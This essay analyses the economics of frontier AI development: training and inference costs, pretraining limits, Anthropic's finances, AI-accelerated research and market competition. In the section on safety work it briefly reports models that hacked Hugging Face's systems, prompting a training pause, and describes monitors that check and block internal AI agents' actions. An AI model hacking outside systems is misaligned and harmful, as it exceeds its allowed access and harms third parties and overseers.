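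Danger does not always start at the frontier. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. Similar specialised systems could be relevant to biological weapons, and high training costs would do little to restrict access to them. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that while only a few organisations have powerful models, those organisations can accumulate power, whatever the effect on safety.

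### If pretraining reaches a ceiling

By early 2025, the latest large pretraining runs had reportedly disappointed several leading developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what would happen if that kind of scaling had reached a limit. One possible cause is a shortage of data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models were training on about 15 trillion. That allows at most a twentyfold increase, and much of the remaining text may be of little use.

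Caputo calls the highest level that pretraining alone can reach the "pretraining frontier". It works like the performance ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' model. If a leader is stuck at this frontier and the cost of reaching it keeps falling 3.9-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget catches up completely in about 1.7 years.

He expects other companies to reach the frontier faster than such a calculation suggests. Large companies already there would need fewer of the chips best suited to pretraining, so chips would become cheaper just as newcomers wanted them. Researchers might leave to start their own companies, because a small team with a good idea would have a real chance of getting ahead.

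Investment could also spread across more developers. Scaling laws have made the results of a large training run fairly predictable, which helps a big company justify putting billions of dollars into a single developer. Caputo thinks that if progress depends instead on uncertain breakthroughs, investors may behave more like venture capitalists and back many developers in the hope that one succeeds.

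This could reduce the leaders' advantage. Suppose, for example, that every research project has a 5% chance of producing a breakthrough. A leader that funds 100 projects will almost certainly find one, while a follower that funds ten has a 40% chance. But ten such followers together fund as many projects as the leader, so one of them is as likely as the leader to find a breakthrough first. The conclusion weakens if the leader is better at choosing projects, or if testing an idea properly takes a very large training run.

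Caputo's argument is weakest on chips. A company that stops enlarging its pretraining runs can use its chips for something else, as developers have done. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining to develop Grok 4. Caputo allows for this and says the industry may stay concentrated if another scarce resource, such as chips specialised for inference, replaces pretraining chips.

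Caputo also sets out a fuller counter-case, in which companies find new ways to turn money into progress. They can use more inference compute on each answer, or use existing models to generate synthetic data for training new ones. If AI systems can do much of the research, companies can also buy new ideas at a fairly predictable price. Each would restore the advantage of having the most compute. Caputo thinks some company will probably break through the pretraining frontier, but that the timing is hard to predict.

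The frontier might therefore stay crowded only for a while, and a follower that needs 1.7 years to reach the ceiling gains little if the leader moves past it after one year. So far, the rapid gains from reasoning models fit the counterargument better. Caputo's main argument still describes what could happen if those gains also ran out before developers found a replacement.

### If the cost moves to running models

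Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of the shift towards inference depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute at deployment or during training.

When a model is deployed, extra inference compute can partly make up for less training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, suggests as a rule of thumb that using ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as using five times as much pretraining. By that rule, a follower that trained its model with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's normal answers by using 27 times as much inference on each. With a hundredth of the training compute, it would need about 720 times as much. Ord's later version gives a wider range for this ratio and notes that gains often level off after a few tenfold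 increases in inference, so a follower with a hundredth of the training compute may not be able to match the leader this way at all.

Whether the smaller one is affordable depends on how many answers the follower has to produce. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10 trillion tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. After about 10 billion answers, in his approximation, running the model has used more compute than pretraining it did.

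| Answers over the model's lifetime | Inference compared with pretraining | Effect on total compute of 27 times as much inference per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | Rises by about a quarter |
| 100 billion | 10 times | Rises about 25-fold |

A developer with few users can therefore make up for a smaller training run fairly cheaply. A company with a mass market is usually better off training a stronger model once and spreading the cost over all its customers. The follower's extra costs also fall with time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of answers of a given quality drops ninefold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 27 times the normal price today would cost today's normal price in 18 months, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

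This shift would also change the economics of the industry. Like software, AI has cost a lot to develop but little to supply to each additional customer. Firms in such industries tend to set low prices to attract as many customers as possible, and only a few firms tend to remain. If every good answer is expensive to produce, size is less of an advantage, and Ord thinks smaller companies may find it easier to compete. They would also have less need for a single enormous data centre, because inference can run in many places.

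The market would still not be open to everyone. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect these companies' internal teams to get compute more cheaply than outside customers do. Customers would also become less equal, because those who can pay for more inference would get better answers.

Ord thinks published weights would matter somewhat less, because they save a follower the cost of training but not the cost of running the model, which is larger in this scenario. The same applies to a thief who wants to offer a stolen model to millions of people. Forethought's earlier version made this claim without the "somewhat", but the qualification seems right, since nobody can spend inference compute on a model without first having its weights. Ord makes an important exception for someone who wants only a few answers, for instance about making a weapon. That person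 can afford to spend an enormous amount on each answer, so heavy inference could make more published models dangerous.

The first systems to match human workers would also have less immediate impact. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies, perhaps millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, it could run only tens of thousands. The systems might cost more than the people they could replace. The leader would earn less from its breakthrough at first and have less to reinvest, which would give rivals and governments more time to respond.

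### If inference goes back into training

Inference inside the training process has almost the opposite effect on competition. A developer can run its best model for a long time, keep the best results and train a new model on them. This works particularly well in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. The cost of the extra inference becomes part of the initial investment, and the finished model can be cheap to run.

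Ord illustrates how far this might go with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It started with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. Searching through thousands of possible continuations made its play stronger but much slower. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the stronger moves directly, and repeated the process many times. Within three days the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network could play at a professional level without searching.

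Most work lacks the clear rules and definite winner that Go has. Ord says it is unclear whether the same cycle would keep improving a language model, and in October 2025 he pointed out that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. If it did work, it would favour developers that can afford to run the most inference before they have anything to sell. Weights would become valuable again, because a copy of the finished model would contain the results of all that inference and cost little to use.

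A leading developer might also improve its internal models for months without releasing them. Rivals could then copy only what they could see, and outsiders who compared released models would underestimate the developer's lead.

### Which kind of difficulty favours whom

The table sets out the likely direction of each effect when the others stay the same.

| What gets harder | Who probably gains | Why | What could reverse it |
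|---|---|---|---|
| Each step costs more, and leaders can pay | Leaders | The capability gap depends on the spending ratio, and slower growth lengthens the follower's wait | Followers find quick and cheap ways to copy |
| Each step costs more than leaders can finance | Followers | Leaders can no longer widen the spending ratio | Leaders find new revenue or investors |
| Chips, power or data run short | Whoever already controls the supply, often leaders | Followers can't quickly buy what they lack | Demand falls and the resource becomes plentiful |
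| Useful performance reaches a ceiling | Followers | Leaders have little left to gain, while costs keep falling for everyone else | A new method raises the ceiling, or customers can't easily switch |
| Progress depends on unpredictable research | Followers as a group | Many small developers can try as many ideas as one large one | Ideas need huge training runs to test, or leaders automate research |
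| Finished advances are hard to copy | Leaders | Each follower has to pay for its own training and research | Staff move, weights leak or developers publish their methods |
| Good answers take more inference at deployment | Developers with few users, and owners of chips | Training becomes a smaller part of total cost | Inference stops improving results, or large companies run models much more cheaply |
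| Training takes more inference | Leaders | The initial investment grows and much of the progress stays private | The finished model leaks, or others can distil it |

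## Measurements of what each advance costs

Rising costs favour the leading developers only while they can pay, so it matters how quickly costs grow and how much capability the money buys. Evidence up to December 2026 indicates that a developer keeping up the present pace pays more for each further gain of the same size. But costs have not clearly begun to rise more steeply from one gain to the next, and they may be rising less steeply at Anthropic, whose finances recently became public, than at other developers.

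### Training costs from 2016 to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed early estimate of training costs. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released.

A developer can reuse its chips after a training run, so charging their full price to one model would overstate that model's cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charged each model for the value that the chips lost while training it, plus the cost of electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear. At that rate, a new $30,000 chip would lose about $2,400 in value during three months of training.

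By this method, training a frontier model became 2.4 times as expensive each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced training runs at the rates cloud companies charge to rent chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any single model.

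GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the data, at $40 million. If costs kept growing at the same rate, the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 and roughly $550 million in March 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure of $500 million for a frontier run, although the two estimates may not include the same costs.

The $40 million figure excludes experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. For GPT-4 and three other models, Cottier and colleagues assumed each whole project used between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run. On that assumption, staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total, and electricity made up 2–6%.

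A developer that buys its own chips also needs far more money upfront than the training cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amount they counted toward the model's cost. An established company can spread that purchase over many models, but a newcomer has to raise the full sum or find someone willing to rent it the chips.

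### How fast inputs are growing now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Training compute has grown faster, fivefold a year since 2020, because each dollar buys more computation over time. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year, but their estimate goes back to 2016, so the difference doesn't show that cost growth has sped up.

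| Measure | Change each year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5 times |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 14 points more |
| Length of task that the best systems complete half the time | About 7 times |

Developers rarely disclose the compute used to train their newest models, so the recent part of the training trend is uncertain. Among the training runs whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, the largest is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

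Investment in data centres is easier to observe. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. That total is a poor measure of what an advance costs, because companies also use the same chips to serve customers and build data centres for demand they expect years later. Measuring how much goes into developing models requires information from inside a company.

### What Anthropic spends

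Anthropic published a prospectus in autumn 2026 for its planned stock market listing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to split the company's compute spending between serving customers and development.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
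| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use (minimum estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |

Two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not publish the split among those three, so the cost of any one model is unknown. The figures do show that spending on development grew much faster than spending on serving customers.

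Development became more affordable for Anthropic even as it became more expensive, because the company's revenue grew faster than its compute spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, that spending fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made its first operating profit.

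Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Revenue grew by about 45% in that quarter, after more than doubling in the one before. If growth keeps slowing, Anthropic may be unable to finance the next increase in compute, which would help the developers behind it.

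### How fast capability is growing

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The pace may have picked up in late 2026. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts the best score in November at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. This rate exaggerates the trend, however, because the period ends at a new record and the next few months may bring no further gain.

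METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. That length has doubled every 129 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. By April 2026 it had reached roughly 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. The measure therefore may not show whether the next models improve a lot or a little.

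Longer tests are hard to produce. A METR staff member argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the organisation may struggle to create enough software tasks of the required length. AI agents have already built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). These precisely specified projects would take people weeks or months, and the agents completed them imperfectly. But individual projects don't give a success rate, so they can't replace longer tests.

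The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR had access to the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' annual gains rose from about 15 points to about 29.

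Including unreleased models strengthens this result. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but the unreleased models continue the steeper rise. Comparing only released models could therefore underestimate how fast a leading developer is progressing.

When METR includes other companies' models, its estimate falls from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025 and gained quickly partly by catching up, in which case the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. But that figure is too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models to the tests.

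These results all cover tasks that a computer or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A company that can train its models cheaply on gradable tasks has a strong incentive to improve on those tasks first.

### What a further gain costs

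Dividing the growth in inputs by the growth in capability seems like a natural test of rising difficulty. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year while the index gains 14 points, each ten-point gain multiplies training costs by about 2.4. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, each ten-point gain would multiply them by about 8. On this comparison, reasoning made each further gain cheaper than it would otherwise have been, although costs kept rising.

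Some of the increase in cost also comes from moving quickly. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use for the Epoch index, spending 3.5 times as much accounts for about 8 of the 14 points gained in a year, and better chips and algorithms account for the other 6. A developer with a flat budget and access to the same chips and methods would still gain those 6 points a year, so it would reach the leader's next level in well over two years instead of one.

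Anthropic's accounts allow a rough calculation for one company. In the first half of 2025 it spent at least $1.20 billion on development compute while its models were gaining 15 index points a year, or about $160 million a point. A year later it spent $5.93 billion while they were gaining 29 points a year, or about $410 million a point. The cost of a point rose about 2.5-fold, but would have risen nearly fivefold if its models had still been gaining 15 points a year.

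This calculation has a timing problem because compute that Anthropic bought in early 2026 may have gone into models released later. The total also includes internal use unrelated to training. But for the cost per point to have stayed level, the first-half spending would have to overstate the real increase in development costs by a factor of 2.5, which seems too large an error for timing alone to explain.

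A more basic difficulty is that the size of an index point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it refits the scores as new models and tests arrive. Nobody knows whether going from 160 to 170 is as useful, or as large an intellectual step, as going from 130 to 140.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Over the same period, this length has grown about sevenfold a year and training compute only fivefold, so systems now complete longer tasks for each unit of training compute. Progress is therefore getting easier when measured in hours, but it still takes ever more compute when measured in index points, because a fivefold increase each year brings the same 14 points. Both measures are valid, so a claim that AI is getting harder to develop has to specify the unit.

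Investors and governments may do better to measure an advance by the value of what the system can do. A model that can work for two days without help might earn much more than twice as much as one that can work for one day, or hardly more if someone has to check everything it produces. Anthropic's revenue suggests that its recent gains were worth far more to customers than they cost to develop, but revenue also depends on sales effort and how well rivals are doing.

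### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely. Hobbs and colleagues' figures imply nearly threefold growth a year. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold rate, and one estimate they cite is tenfold.

The Epoch index suggests a lower figure. It rises 14 points a year, and by the slope mentioned above, fivefold annual growth in training compute explains 10 or 11 of those points. Efficiency would have to grow only 1.7-fold a year to explain the rest. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the same method puts efficiency growth for its models at about 2-fold a year before October 2025 and about 17-fold a year afterwards.

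The range is this large partly because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a small change in the measured pace of progress implies a much larger change in efficiency growth. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration on Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, which is equivalent to efficiency growing about 6-fold to about 130-fold a year.

Researchers also measure different things. An experiment with small models may miss much of an algorithm's benefit at the frontier. Some of the improvement in reasoning models comes from extra inference compute, which the developer or its customers pay for. Researchers who count only training compute wrongly attribute that improvement to better algorithms.

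The disagreement makes a large difference to a company's budget. To get ten times as much effective compute next year, a company needs about 3.3 times as much training compute as it has now if efficiency triples, but no additional compute if efficiency grows tenfold.

### How much AI contributes to research

Developers increasingly use AI to find better algorithms. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on a scale from no AI to full automation. Its model Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request and a person approves the result. By Anthropic's account, the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and no part of the work was fully automated.

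Claude also produced the ratings. Anthropic checked them against its staff's judgements and found exact agreement 59% of the time, compared with 35% when two staff members rated the same task. The ratings seem reasonably consistent. But even if AI leads a high share of tasks, research may not speed up to the same degree, because the remaining tasks may limit its pace. People at leading laboratories still choose what to work on and how to allocate compute.

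OpenAI has a more ambitious target of an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress". That statement, too, comes from the developer and describes an aim more than a measured result.

People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that participants typically reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

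Experiments have found even smaller effects. METR (2026) reported that experienced software developers had taken 19% longer to complete tasks when they used early-2025 AI. In a later round, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. They may also understate the time saved, because some of the developers and tasks that gained most from AI dropped out of the experiment.

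METR based its estimate for Anthropic on the company's overall progress instead of individual tasks. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and does not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

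Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used its result to calculate how much AI must be speeding up researchers (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

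In Cotra's simple model of research, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then adjusts upward for rising difficulty, since faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. She finally estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

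Her figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because both numbers are very uncertain. Her more useful result is that AI will have to contribute more every year to keep progress at twice its old pace if the developer doesn't buy compute any faster. In this account, progress is still getting harder, and the developer is responding with AI labour instead of additional staff.

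The main objection to METR's estimate is that it may understate how much spending matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes compute for training a model from compute for research. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute. But if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them.

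Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute raised to the power 0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. Once he counts the additional research compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The near-fivefold increase in Anthropic's development spending fits his argument, although some of that increase would have been needed just to maintain the earlier pace.

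Tadepalli's objection matters in practice because rivals with enough money can buy research compute but not an unreleased Anthropic model. The more such models contribute to the acceleration, the harder it is for rivals to match it by spending more. If he is right, a well-funded follower has a better chance of matching it.

Outsiders can't determine from the published evidence how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that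 the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. If so, some of Anthropic's advantage consists of methods that rivals could copy if they knew them.

The data also don't show whether the acceleration will build on itself. A one-time jump to a faster pace fits them about as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, so the condition for self-sustaining progress remains untested. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. The company's prospectus says it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

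### Chips, power and time

Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is short of compute and has more demand from customers than it can serve. Both can be true, because a company short of chips can put development first and leave some customers waiting.

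The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading developers' training runs. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Leading developers can grow faster than the supply because they use only part of it. Epoch AI expects them to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth will depend more on global chip production.

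If a group of developers had a tenth of the world's AI computing power and expanded fivefold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, the group would need the entire total in a little over three years. Capital spending would have to grow faster to delay this, which is difficult because it is already nearly $1 trillion a year.

Scarcity has begun to affect prices. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips, under a contract that runs into 2029 but allows Anthropic to leave early. Anthropic is also starting to buy chips and install them in rented data centres. This could lower its operating costs but requires more money upfront, which makes things harder for newcomers.

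Securing electricity and building data centres takes longer. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million US homes, and one that size takes around two years to build. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the growth of training runs can probably continue until 2030.

Developers have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027.

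If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. They could also connect several data centres for one run. Any developer can train for longer, but the richest can more easily obtain the chips and construction that these alternatives require.

### The cost of running models

A fixed level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper to use, as Anthropic's newer models show. The company says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. It attributes both reductions to a mix of lower prices and greater efficiency.

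In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, which could help pay for training and research. The profit from serving customers therefore helps the leader finance next year's performance. Cheaper answers also help followers that want last year's performance.

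These accounts also partly test Ord's argument that expensive inference at deployment could weaken the largest developers. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year before. Its costs therefore still resemble those of a software business. But a chip shortage probably held down the serving share, so it could rise when the new capacity arrives.

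### Safety work and training pauses

Developers use part of their compute to check and control their systems. Anthropic measured this for one week in July 2026 and found that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety, as did 12% of the compute used by AI systems doing research. If work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so the true shares may be higher. The measurement doesn't show a trend because it covers only one week.

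As AI does more of the research, it needs more supervision. In August, around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action and blocks about one in 47,000, which people then review. A second monitor reads the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people review around 50. Much of this checking is automated, so its cost may stay modest, but each additional agent adds to it.

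Safety problems can also slow a developer down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause delays the next model while the developer keeps paying for chips and staff. The loss is smaller if the chips can do other work in the meantime, such as serving customers waiting for capacity.

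Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. METR's assessment, which continued until late October, still put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate.

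## Observation of the market for frontier models

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company matched it for almost a year. Training costs have multiplied since then, yet more companies now compete for the lead. By November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were overtaking one another within weeks. At least six other developers were less than a year behind the leader that summer. Rising costs have not yet driven most developers out of the market, mainly because demand has also grown quickly.

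### How many firms a market can support

A developer pays a large fixed cost to build a frontier model and a much smaller cost to serve each extra user. A standard economic model shows how many firms can survive under these conditions. It assumes that all firms sell the same product at the same cost, and that the price falls as they supply more in total. Before paying its fixed cost, each of N firms then earns V/(N + 1)<sup>2</sup>, where V measures the size of the market. New firms enter until this profit only just covers the fixed cost, F, so:

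N + 1 = √(V/F)

| Market size (V) | Fixed cost (F) | Number of firms (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 |

If the fixed cost quadruples, five of the nine firms have to leave, but if the market also quadruples, there is room for nine again. The number of firms the market can support therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the fixed cost.

Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the whole market had grown as fast as Anthropic, N + 1 would have doubled, and the number of firms could have risen from nine to 19. The number of frontier developers has not grown nearly that much. Anthropic's sales probably overstate the growth of the market, because some of its customers would otherwise have paid a rival. Developers also choose how much to spend on training. If a larger market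 leads them to spend more on competing with each other, training costs (F) rise along with market size (V), and the growth does not make room for new firms.

The result also depends on how firms compete. If they sell identical products and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to the cost of serving a user. No firm can then recover the fixed cost, and only one can stay in business. In late 2024 the market looked a little like this. *Neural Network Effects*, a post from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reported that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92% since GPT-4, and that some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs.

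Anthropic's accounts no longer fit that description, since it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the costs of serving customers in the first half of 2026. Rivals still seem to limit what it can charge. On 9 November it cut the price of its best model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, 20% less than its predecessor.

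In an early analysis, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models. Besides the fixed cost, they pointed to scarce chips, data and talent, and to the savings from adapting a single model to many uses.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm could supply more cheaply than several, but more than one firm may still survive in it. In the model above, all nine firms stay in business, even though one firm could always supply the market more cheaply by paying for one training run instead of nine. Vipra and Korinek also allowed for a small number of leading producers. The INET post on their later work adds several forces that could still tip the market towards one firm. Customers may stick with the system they know, a popular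 model may collect more data from its users, and the leading firm may use its own AI to develop the next model faster.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Korinek and Vipra later counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. GPT-4 was 19 months old by then, so these companies were less than 19 months behind the frontier, but few were at it.

By June 2026, when OpenAI's o1 was 18 months old, at least nine developers had passed its score of about 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is fewer than the 14 in the earlier count, but it doesn't prove that the field has shrunk. The two counts use different tests, and Epoch AI scores only models with enough published results, which may leave out smaller companies.

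| Developer | Best score, June 2026 | Points behind the leader | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | Under 1 month |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 months |
| xAI | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 months |

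The scores come from Epoch AI, and the last column assumes that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Two developers were at the frontier, four were within seven points of it, and all nine were within a year of it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, which matches the top of this table.

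That description was out of date five months later, in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on another index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta, Baidu and Thinking Machines Lab released cheaper models at about the same time. Meta priced one of them at $0.10 per million input tokens, one-eightieth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their best models. This resembles the market Vipra and Korinek expected, with price competition behind the frontier, except that three companies share the top.

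The membership of the leading group has changed more than its size. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek included Inflection AI and Cohere among the leading laboratories, but neither is among the nine in the table. The table does include xAI, which the INET post describes as a new entrant.

### How often the lead changes

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, after 352 days. Epoch AI found that by June 2026 the top place on its index had changed hands 17 times, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks. No model after GPT-4 led for as long as 100 days.

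These figures make the competition look closer than it was, because they count a change of lead even when both models come from the same laboratory. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Together the two models kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. Globaia uses the same index and counts only 12 changes of lead between laboratories from GPT-4 to November 2026.

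Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, while the range of uncertainty around a leading model's score is about 12 points wide. So some of the new leaders may have been no better than the old ones. Epoch AI says several of the leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

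More frequent releases also shorten leads, because developers replace their own leading models sooner. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that began with ChatGPT. Short leads are good evidence that no company is far ahead of the others, but we can infer little from them about how much a newcomer would have to spend to compete.

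Which model leads also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that, in Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of OpenAI's previous model in programming but behind Gemini 4 Carbon in automating business tasks. Developers choose which results to announce, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an independent index.

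### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to study because anyone can run and test them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since 2023, or about seven points on its index. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or eight points.

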